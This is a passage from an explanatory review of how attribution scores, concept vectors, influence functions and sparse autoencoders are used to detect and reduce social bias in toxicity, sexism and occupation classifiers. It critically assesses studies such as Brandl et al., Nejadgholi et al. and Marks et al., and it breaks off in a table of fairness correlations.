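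The explanations are much weaker evidence, because they cover only two misclassified tweets. One is an offensive tweet about "Gutmenschen" (do-gooders), which the German far right uses to disparage opponents. The left-wing classifier gave this tweet a 0.54 probability of being offensive, and the right-wing classifier gave it 0.09. SHAP scored "Gutmenschen" at 0.45 in the first classifier and 0.09 in the second, so the word accounts for most of the difference. Wich and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, where the word and its variants appear 54 times in the right-wing tweets and 38 times in the left-wing ones. Their explanation is plausible but weak, because 16 extra occurrences are few for such a large gap.

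The other tweet is a harmless complaint about Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. The left-wing classifier scored it 0.96, the neutral one 0.35 and the right-wing one 0.10. The word "Kanzler" (chancellor) pushed the prediction towards "offensive" only in the left-wing classifier, whose non-offensive training tweets never contained it. Wich and colleagues call this part of their study a proof of concept.

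Aksenov, Bourgonje and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained Classification of Political Bias in German News*, studied bias in news articles, which the classifier is meant to detect. They collected 47,362 articles from 34 publishers and trained models to place each one on a five-point scale from far left to far right. To rank words over many texts, they took the ten tokens that received the most attention in BERT's first layer for every article at the two extremes, then pooled the results.

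The far-right list includes "Willkommenskultur" (a welcoming attitude to immigrants, which the far right often mocks), "Islam", "Diversity" and, again, "Gutmenschen". Most of the far-left list, by contrast, consists of ordinary words such as "wirkt" (works) and "seither" (since). Aksenov and colleagues caution that these are not necessarily the words behind the predictions. First-layer attention shows only how BERT begins to process a text. The BERT-based models also performed worse than a model based on word frequencies, with an F1 of at most 0.38 compared with 0.43. And because the far-right training articles came from just two publishers, the far-right list could partly reflect the habits of those newsrooms.

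### The author's record

Some hate speech classifiers use information about the author as well as the text. *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* (Mosca, Wich and Groh, 2021) compared two classifiers on 16,849 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. One used only the tweet, while the other also used the author's vocabulary, taken from all their tweets in the dataset, and their network of followers. The extra information raised overall F1 from 0.829 to 0.872, and F1 for sexist tweets from 0.703 to 0.832.

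To test how the second classifier used this information, Mosca and colleagues wrote a hostile tweet about Muslims and attributed it to three users from the dataset. The classifier gave a 64% probability of racism for a user with other racist tweets, 19% for one with no hateful tweets, and 12% for one with sexist tweets. Shapley values showed that the words of the tweet contributed about the same amount each time. The user's vocabulary and network raised the probability only for the user with racist tweets.

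Only the author changed in this controlled test, so the drop from 64% to 19% would reveal the dependence even without Shapley values. The values also separate the text's contribution from the author's. But the test used one tweet and one user of each type, so it can't show how common the effect is. The gain in F1 may also be partly misleading, because the tweets came from only about 2,000 users and Mosca and colleagues divided them at random. Many authors therefore probably appeared in both the training and the test data, and a model that recognises an author's vocabulary could predict the label from that person's other tweets.

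Adding the author's record also reduced a different bias. The text-only classifier gave a 75% probability of racism to the tweet about Muslims but only 24% to a similar one about Black people, so it missed the second tweet. The classifier with author information gave that tweet 55%. Moderators often consider someone's record too, and it may be reasonable for a classifier to do the same, but it is then likely to miss a racist tweet from someone with a clean record.

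### Gendered words and stereotypes

A sexism detector can learn the same kind of shortcut as a toxicity classifier and treat the word "women" as evidence of sexism. *Explainable AI Discloses Gender Bias in Sexism Detection Algorithm* (2025) reports gender bias of this general kind in BERT and three related models, even though the models were very good at separating sexist from non-sexist comments.

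Paired sentences give firmer evidence because only the gender differs. *Integrating Explainability for Sentiment Interpretation, Misclassification, and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a sentiment classifier on sentences that were identical except for phrases such as "Women in STEM" and "Men in STEM". The classifier assigned systematically different sentiment scores to the two versions, and this difference is the evidence of bias, as in other swap tests. The attribution scores also differed.

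In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) tested whether explanations pick out the words that people consider stereotyped. They trained BERT to recognise statements that express gender stereotypes, with an F1 of 0.71. Three crowd workers then highlighted the words that indicated the stereotype in each stereotyped statement that the model had classified correctly. Jeyaraj and Delany used the Jaccard index to measure agreement. The index is the number of words that appear in both selections divided by the number that appear in at least one. If a person marks "women" and "emotional" and a method marks "emotional" and "leaders", the index is 1/3.

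| Method | Words marked by at least two of three people (1,328 texts) | Words marked by all three (540 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |

The ranking of the methods depends on how much agreement the annotators had to reach. SHAP was among the best on the first set and the worst on the second. A combination of three methods, chosen after trying many, reached 38.2% on the first set, hardly better than attention alone. The annotators did not agree closely with one another either, so no method could have come near 100%.

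SHAP, integrated gradients and attention selected almost the same words, with an overlap of 93% to 96%. This is surprising because such methods often disagree in other studies. One likely reason is how Jeyaraj and Delany turned scores into selections. They set a threshold for each method to fit the human highlights, and all the methods ended up selecting more words per text than people did. Methods that select most of the words in a short statement will overlap whatever their scores are.

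Jeyaraj and Delany also found that the explanations rarely included "he", "she" or "her". But they had excluded stopwords, the very common words that many text-processing tools remove, and standard stopword lists include pronouns, so the result does not show that the classifier did not use pronouns. The study also measures the plausibility of explanations rather than their faithfulness.

### Biographies and court cases

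Two datasets can be used to study how fairness relates to explanations, because each contains rationales and information about a social group. BIOS, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, consists of short English biographies labelled with the person's occupation and gender. The model predicts the occupation, a task that resembles recruitment, for which companies now also use large language models. ECtHR contains 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each with a list of factual paragraphs. The model predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights are at issue, such as the right to a fair trial.

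*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) uses parts of the BIOS and ECtHR datasets. The BIOS part contains 10,000 biographies in five medical occupations. In the training data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. People had marked the relevant words in 100 of the biographies. The ECtHR part contains 4,500 cases, each involving a violation of one of five articles. The paper compares cases against Eastern European states, which made up 80% of the training cases, with cases against other states. The ECtHR rationales are whole paragraphs extracted automatically, so they are only a rough substitute for human judgement.

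### A classifier with a known bias

Brandl and colleagues first created a bias on purpose by removing the biographies of all male nurses and psychologists, and of all female surgeons, dentists and physicians, from the training data. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the resulting data had an F1 score of 0 out of 100 for male nurses and 14.8 for female surgeons.

They then explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the tokens. Averaged over the test biographies, "Mrs." and "she" were among the strongest words in favour of "nurse" for women, and "he" was the strongest word against it for men. For female surgeons, "she" and "her" counted against "surgeon". This is a ranking over a dataset, but it is better evidence than most such rankings because the researchers planted the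 bias and knew what the explanation should show. It is also an easy case, since few real datasets contain no male nurses at all.

Brandl and colleagues tried four remedies on this data. Three left the F1 for male nurses at zero. The fourth replaced pronouns with "they", titles with "Mx" and all names with a placeholder, and it raised the F1 to 61.5 for male nurses and 69.1 for female surgeons. The gendered words also disappeared from the LRP lists, but this proves nothing by itself, because the researchers had removed those words from the test biographies too. The improvement in F1 is the real evidence. (Another approach, removing gender features inside the classifier, leaves the text unchanged.)

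### Fairer models and better explanations

The main experiment used the real data and asked whether making a model fairer also improves its explanations, or the reverse. Brandl and colleagues compared an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with five methods for improving fairness:

- **Oversampling** repeats examples from the smaller group, such as male nurses, until both groups are equally common under each label.
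- **Neutral wording** is the replacement of pronouns, titles and names described above.
- **Group-robust training** combines oversampling with extra weight on groups for which the model does badly.
- **Spectral decoupling** penalises very large output scores, on the theory that overconfidence comes from relying on too few features.
- **Debiased focal loss** reduces the influence of examples on which a second model can easily predict that the classifier will succeed.

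They also tested three self-explaining models, which select some of the words as a rationale and classify from those alone. The first is the basic design. The second adds an adversarial classifier that uses the words left out, which pushes the model to select everything relevant. The third trains the model to perform as well as another model that reads the whole text with attention weights.

The table gives F1 for each group and the overlap with the reference rationales. If a rationale contains *k* words, the overlap is the share of them that are also among the model's *k* highest-scoring words. For ECtHR, the overlap is calculated over paragraphs instead of words.

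| Training method | BIOS, F1 men | BIOS, F1 women | BIOS, overlap | ECtHR, F1 Eastern Europe | ECtHR, F1 other states | ECtHR, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 87.5 | 52.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 48.8 |
| Oversampling | 83.8 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 50.5 |
| Neutral wording | 82.5 | 86.8 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| Group-robust training | 84.2 | 86.4 | 48.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 49.8 |
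| Spectral decoupling | 85.6 | 86.6 | 49.4 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 49.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.5 | 86.4 | 45.5 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 49.2 |
| Rationale, basic | 82.2 | 83.9 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 57.1 |
| Rationale, with opponent | 81.8 | 85.0 | 44.3 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 54.0 |
| Rationale, with attention | 82.4 | 85.4 | 50.7 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 50.9 |

Most of the fairness methods did not make the model fairer. On BIOS, only spectral decoupling clearly narrowed the gap between men and women, from 2.0 points to 1.0, partly by lowering the F1 for women. On ECtHR, every method widened the gap, although two improved results for both groups. The self-explaining models matched the rationales better than the ordinary model on ECtHR and worse on BIOS, and their F1 was generally lower. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and the quality of explanations are independent.

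They reached this conclusion by comparing the rows of such tables, without calculating a correlation. The correlation between the worse-served group's F1 and the overlap is about 0.49 across the nine BIOS models and about −0.54 across the eight ECtHR models. With so few models, neither figure is reliably different from zero, and the opposite signs count against any general rule, but these results do not show that F1 and overlap are unrelated. The differences in fairness were also small compared with the noise. For example, the ordinary model's two-point gap on BIOS is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.2.

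Brandl and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by checking how well a model could predict the right label from the highest-scoring words alone. The fairness methods hardly changed this measure, which stayed between 87.3 and 88.5 on BIOS. To evaluate every method with the same model, they ran the check on a separate, larger RoBERTa. The result shows whether the selected words are informative, but only indirectly whether the original classifier relied on them.

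One of their side experiments separates procedural fairness from outcome fairness. They froze each trained classifier and tested how well a simple add-on could predict gender from the classifier's internal representations of biographies in other professions. Accuracy was 93.2% for the ordinary model and 65.4% for the one trained on neutral wording. Yet the neutral-wording model had the largest gap between men and women of all nine models, at 4.2 points. Its procedure was fairer because it had less access to gender, but its results were less equal. An explanation that correctly showed no reliance on pronouns would not have revealed this gap.

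The main experiment compared explanations with reference rationales. It did not compare the scores of gendered words with measured bias, so these results do not show whether a high score on "she" can reveal a biased prediction.

### Explanations that change without fairness

A later study of court cases, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, measured faithfulness on the classifier itself. It used all 11,000 ECtHR cases, ten articles and LegalBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal texts. Its method for reducing bias draws on the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence. During training, a penalty pushed apart the model's representations of 38 pairs of opposites on these two dimensions.

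The penalty did not make the model fairer. Averaged over five training runs, the gap between ethnic groups in how often the model predicted a violation went from 0.119 to 0.117, and the gap between genders went from 0.149 to 0.156. Overall F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.656, which is close to the variation between runs. The explanations also became less faithful. When the researchers masked everything except the 5% of tokens with the highest SHAP scores, the predicted probability changed by 0.128 on average in the ordinary model and by 0.170 in the penalised one. A smaller change means that the highlighted tokens come closer to reproducing the prediction. The change was larger in the penalised model in all five runs.

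In a control experiment, the researchers paired the same words at random, so that the pairs no longer expressed warmth or competence. The measure worsened by almost as much, from 0.123 to 0.162. The loss of faithfulness therefore came from this type of penalty in general, not from the stereotypes. An auditor would have been wrong to infer a change in fairness from the change in the explanations.

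The faithfulness result has some technical weaknesses. The SHAP scores came from 128 altered versions of each text, fewer than the number of tokens in most of these long documents. Results from integrated gradients, which needs no such sampling, moved in the same direction, so the small sample probably does not explain the finding. Masking 95% of a text also creates unnatural inputs, a common problem with masking.

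The fairness result is harder to interpret because the study grouped cases by keyword search. For gender, 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a keyword and 69 did not, so comparing the two groups reveals little about how the model treats men and women. The split for ethnicity, 136 against 864, is more informative. Since no version of the model became fairer, the study cannot show what happens to explanations when fairness improves.

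### Whether highlights help people correct the bias

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people respond to it well. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this with occupation predictions. Participants read short biographies, saw a classifier's recommendation with the influential words highlighted, and then made their own predictions.

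The highlights did not help participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but they did affect how willing participants were to follow the classifier. When the highlighted words were gendered and irrelevant to the job, participants more often overruled recommendations that matched a gender stereotype. When the words looked relevant, participants tended to follow the classifier, even when it made a stereotyped mistake. Highlighting "she" thus served as a general warning about the classifier, which participants would not get if the model inferred gender from professional-sounding words.

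*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which participants saw an AI's recommendations alongside explanations based on a fairness criterion. The explanations slightly improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. The study also suggests that people may shift their decisions towards the idea of fairness used in the explanation, so the designers' choice of criterion can influence the outcome.

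## Explanations by concept, training example and internal feature

Word scores apply only to words in the text, so they can't measure the effect of a comment's general tone, identify the training comments that caused a classifier's mistake, or separate a network's internal cues for gender from its cues for profession. Other methods can do these things, but they require the auditor to supply different information. Some require the auditor to suspect a particular bias first, which limits their ability to find unexpected ones.

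### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector represents an idea, such as negative sentiment, as a direction inside the model. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the technique for image classifiers in 2018. In *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues used it to test whether a toxicity classifier treats sentiment the same way for every social group.

They defined each concept with example sentences. For sentiment in general, they filled the template "They are ..." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive. The classifier turns every sentence into a vector *r*, and the average over 50 randomly chosen sentences is the concept vector:

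*v* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + ... + *r*₅₀) / 50

The next step is to measure how the score for a label, *h*, responds when the vector of some other text *x* moves slightly in the direction of *v*. This sensitivity is the gradient of *h* at that text, multiplied by the concept vector:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*r*ₓ) · *v*

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the concept vector for "very negative" was (0.8, 0.3), and the gradient of the toxicity score for some tweet was (0.5, −0.2). The sensitivity would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34. Because this is positive, slightly more negative sentiment would raise the tweet's toxicity score.

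Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated the sensitivity for 1,000 random tweets. The TCAV score is the share of those tweets for which the sensitivity is positive. They repeated this with 100 concept vectors per concept, each from a different random sample of sentences, and averaged the results. TCAV ignores the size of the effect, so a score of 1 means the concept would raise the label's score for every tweet, but possibly by very little.

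### Praise that counts towards toxicity

The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on Civil Comments, with separate outputs for general toxicity and for types such as insults, threats and identity attacks. Its developer had already trained it to reduce bias.

With sentences of the form "They are ...", the results were as expected. Very negative adjectives had a TCAV score of 0.87 for toxicity, and neutral and positive ones scored 0. Of the two controls, swear words scored 0.88 and a "concept" made of random tweets scored 0. To check the size of the effect, the team appended the sentences to tweets. The very negative sentences raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, while the positive ones hardly changed it.

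The team then replaced "They" with each of the seven groups from HateCheck, and with "These people" for comparison. The table shows TCAV scores for six of the groups.

| Subject of the sentence | Toxicity, very negative | Toxicity, neutral | Toxicity, very positive | Identity attack, neutral | Identity attack, very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
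| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Sentences like "Black people are wonderful" therefore pushed 92% of the tweets towards "toxic" and 99% towards "identity attack". Praise for women had no such effect. For the seventh group, disabled people, the classifier was instead not sensitive enough to hostile statements about them.

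Each concept vector mixes the group with the adjective. The most likely explanation for these scores, which Nejadgholi and colleagues share, is that the identity term outweighs the sentiment, not that the classifier treats praise as toxic. The researchers measured the rise in probability only for the "They are ..." sentences, so the results don't show how many harmless comments about these groups the classifier would flag. The results do show that a model trained for fairer outcomes can still use the same evidence differently for different groups, which is a failure of procedural fairness.

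An auditor has to supply the concept, the example sentences and the groups, and needs access to the model's internal vectors. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out that methods tied to a fixed set of concepts can miss whatever else the model has learned. A bias against a group missing from the list, or one linked to a concept that nobody defined, would stay hidden. The chosen set can still produce unexpected results. For gay people, the label "sexually explicit" had scores between 0.73 and 0.88 at every level of sentiment, which few people would have thought to check.

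### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training examples that most influenced it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. If a classifier flags "I am a gay man", the method could in principle list the training comments that contributed most to that prediction.

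The direct way to measure the influence of a training example would be to remove it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the result from the trained model:

influence of *z* on *x* = ∇*L*(*x*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example, *x* is the text whose prediction is being explained, and *L* is the loss. The loss for *x* is calculated using the model's own prediction as the correct label. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, so they show how training on each text would change the weights. *H*, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Dividing by *H* reduces the contribution of weights that the rest of the training data strongly constrains.

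Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradients are −0.5 for *x* and −0.8 for *z*, and *H* is 2. The influence is (−0.5 × −0.8) / 2 = 0.2. It is positive because training on either text would move the weight in the same direction, so removing *z* should make the model less confident about *x*. A negative influence means that removing *z* should make the model more confident about *x*.

### A shortcut traced to its training data

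Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested influence functions on BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. Models often answer "implied" too readily when the two sentences share most of their words.

On one test pair, BERT correctly answered that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most influenced this answer each had two sentences with overlapping words, but had nothing to do with managers or the passive voice. One consisted of the same sentence twice, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". This suggests that BERT got the right answer by relying on word overlap, a shortcut that would produce errors on other pairs. Scores for single words could not have revealed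 this shortcut, because it is a relation between two sentences.

Han and colleagues also measured the pattern across test pairs by fitting a curve relating training pairs' influence to their share of overlapping words. The most influential pairs, both for and against a prediction, tended to have high overlap. When they added "not" to the second sentence of the test pairs, overlap became much less important and training pairs with negations became more influential. They caution that finding a feature in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploits it.

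The example shows how an auditor could trace a bias to its source, but the study did not test identity terms. Tracing bias might be easier in a toxicity classifier. On sentiment, which depends more on single words, the influential examples largely agreed with gradient-based word scores.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The formula is guaranteed to be accurate only for a strictly convex model (one whose loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl) that has finished training. Deep networks are not convex, and developers often stop training early. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory does not hold for such models, but argue that the estimates can still be informative. To calculate the estimates for BERT, Han and colleagues had to add a damping term that makes the Hessian behave as if the model were convex. They chose the term's size so that the calculation would finish in a reasonable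 time.

They checked the estimates by removing 10% of the training examples and retraining from five random starting points. On the sentence pairs, removing the most supportive examples lowered the model's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing random examples changed it by 0.1%. For sentiment, the reductions were 6.0% and 1.7%. This is good evidence that the top tenth of the ranking contains useful information. The tests give little evidence about individual examples, because each removed 1,000 at once. This matters because an auditor would usually read only the first few. Koh and Liang's results suggest that the estimates get less accurate further down the ranking.

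The method is slow, too. Han and colleagues reduced the training set to 10,000 examples and fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's layers, yet explaining one prediction took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. At the same rate per training example, explaining one prediction from a model trained on the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments would take about 30 hours.

To use influence functions, auditors must have the training data and the model's weights, so they usually have to work for the developer or with its help. Because influence functions don't rely on a list of groups or concepts, they can uncover a bias that nobody suspected. But someone must first find a particular prediction suspicious, and then notice what the influential examples have in common.

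### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for concepts inside a model without naming them in advance. Individual neurons, the single numbers in a model's vectors, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of many neurons.

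A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector *x* as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + ... + *f*ₘ*v*ₘ

Each *v* is a feature's direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so most features have zero strength in any one text. The vector for a word in a nurse's biography might be reconstructed as 0.9 of one feature plus 0.6 of another, with thousands of others at zero. To find out what a feature represents, a person or a language model reads the texts in which it is strongest. If those texts are all about women, the reader gives the feature a label such as "female words".

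The label a person gives a feature depends on the texts they read. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it activated on mentions of heart valve replacements.

### Removing gender from a biography classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to repair a classifier with an extreme bias. They trained the classifier on vectors from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in biographies from the BIOS dataset. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels matched gender as exactly as they matched profession.

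The researchers first estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's predictions, again using integrated gradients but applying it to features instead of words, with zero as the baseline. This produced a list of 67 important features. They then read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

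The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should match the person's gender about 50% of the time. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons neutralised, using the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
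| 55 features removed, using human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features nearly eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender. After retraining, it was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. Almost no neurons were interpretable, so people could not decide which ones to remove. Even selecting neurons with the balanced data worked much less well than removing the features.

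This is stronger evidence than a list of suspicious words, because the researchers changed the classifier and its predictions improved. But they had planted the bias and knew about it when they judged the features, so the experiment did not test whether people can discover a bias they don't already know about. The task had only two professions, and the model was very small by current standards. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's vectors, and the method would miss any bias in that remainder.

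Letting people switch off parts of a classifier is an older idea. *FIND* (2020) applied it to convolutional networks to try to reduce gender bias in classifiers of biographies and abusive tweets. The autoencoders add parts that people find easier to understand. In Marks's study, raters gave the features that mattered most for the biographies an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find the features less clear.

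### Later tests

Several later studies repeated the biography experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised in rare concepts and reported a further improvement. It selected features automatically instead of by human judgement, but this relied on balanced data with gender labels, which Marks's method was meant to do without. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automated benchmark for comparing autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly exceeded the original results by ranking features differently, though people still picked out the ones related to gender. These studies make the original finding more credible, but only for a bias that the researchers already knew about.

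Ahsan and Wallace studied a harder problem, racial bias in medical uses of Gemma 2, a family of generative models from Google. They looked for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They found these associations, which an auditor would want to know about, without having to list the words beforehand.

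To test whether the feature affected the output, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients had little effect. These figures probably exaggerate the role of race, because the researchers chose the strength partly for producing many "yes" answers, and because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may directly add an idea of violence.

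Removing features was less successful than strengthening them. When the models wrote invented case histories, deleting the race feature reduced the share of Black patients in stories about cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. In five more realistic tests, such as assessing a patient's risk from real notes, the researchers removed seven or nine race features at once. The racial gap in the models' answers stayed the same in three tests and shrank slightly in two. A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, though in the fifth it overcorrected. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks the models may spread information about race over many features and mix it with medical concepts. (Other researchers have edited whole directions for race and gender in models that assess job applicants.)

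The features may not even be the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced the vectors fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation. The features they found were almost exclusively the most common ones. If real models behave similarly, an audit could miss the features for groups that texts seldom mention.

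The team then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some of the autoencoders' components fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring, for example, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. A convincing feature label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept. The biography result is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because it rests on the classifier's predictions and not on the labels.

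### Pruning units tied to identity terms

*BiasWipe*, a method from 2024, repairs a toxicity classifier more directly, without searching for readable features. It uses Shapley values to locate the weights behind the classifier's reaction to identity terms, then prunes them by setting them to zero, with no retraining. As with the explanation penalties, the auditor must name the terms in advance, so the method can't find a bias against a group that nobody listed.

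Pruning may also fail to transfer between settings. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) pruned neurons to reduce racial bias in generative models. Average bias fell almost to zero when the test resembled the examples used to choose the neurons. But pruning neurons chosen for financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. The study concludes that models' representations of racial bias are at least partly domain-specific. A classifier pruned with short template sentences could therefore remain biased on real comments.

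### Searching for biases nobody suspected

*Position* (2025) argues that the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders mostly concern tasks where the concept is known beforehand, such as detecting or removing it. It sees the autoencoders' strength as discovering unknown concepts, including ones that bias a model's output. Ahsan and Wallace's results fit this argument, since the race feature exposed the association with incarceration but was of little use for correcting realistic decisions. But they started by looking for race. In an open-ended search, an auditor would have thousands of features to read and no certainty that the important one is among them.

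Any candidate from such a search still needs to be tested on the classifier itself. *UNMASK* (2026) combines the two steps for text classifiers, including ones trained on Civil Comments. It first looks for possible shortcuts, then uses language models to write altered versions of the texts and checks whether the shortcuts affect the predictions. This check works like swapping identity terms, but the auditor no longer has to supply the list of things to swap.

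## How closely word scores track measured bias

A high score on "Muslims" is useful evidence of bias if the predictions with high scores are also the ones that change when the comment is about Christians instead. Most studies of word scores examined only a few texts or words, and Brandl and colleagues' comparison of fairness methods did not relate the scores of gendered words to measured bias. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wang and colleagues compared word scores with measured bias on thousands of comments. Several explanation methods identified a single model's biased predictions, but none reliably identified the fairest of several models.

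### Two measurements for each comment

The study covers race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). Its comments come from Civil Comments and from a dataset that Jigsaw released for a competition in 2019. The competition data draws on the same archive, so agreement between the two datasets is not independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues kept only comments that mention a single group and excluded those with slurs, because a slur can justify a toxic label.

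The researchers fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three generative models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. They explained the predictions with 11 methods, some of which have several versions, such as the mean and the L2 norm, making 16 variants in total.

For every comment *x*, they measured how far the prediction moves when the group changes:

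IU(*x*) = |*f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x*′) over all versions *x*′ about another group|

IU stands for individual unfairness, and *f* is the probability of the label the model chose for the original comment. Suppose the model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and gives the versions about Christians and Jews 0.60 and 0.70. The last two average 0.65, so the individual unfairness is 0.15. The formula averages before it takes the difference, which can hide bias when there are three groups. If the other two versions got 0.65 and 0.95, their average would be 0.80 and the unfairness would be zero, even though each swap changed the prediction by 0.15.

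The other measurement, sensitive token reliance, is the attribution score of the group word in the comment. If there are several such words, it is the score furthest from zero:

reliance(*x*) = *a*ⱼ, where *j* is the group word with the largest |*a*ⱼ|

With scores of 0.2 for "African" and −0.3 for "black", the reliance is −0.3.

Wang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted label, such as comments about Black people that the model classified as toxic. They averaged the absolute values of these correlations and called the result the fairness correlation. A value of 1 would mean that the scores track the bias perfectly within every combination.

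### Biased predictions within one model

The table shows the fairness correlations for race on Civil Comments. Attention rollout and attention flow both combine attention weights across layers. "Absolute" occlusion ignores whether deleting a word raises or lowers the output.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
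| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
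| Progressive Inference | – | 0.03 |

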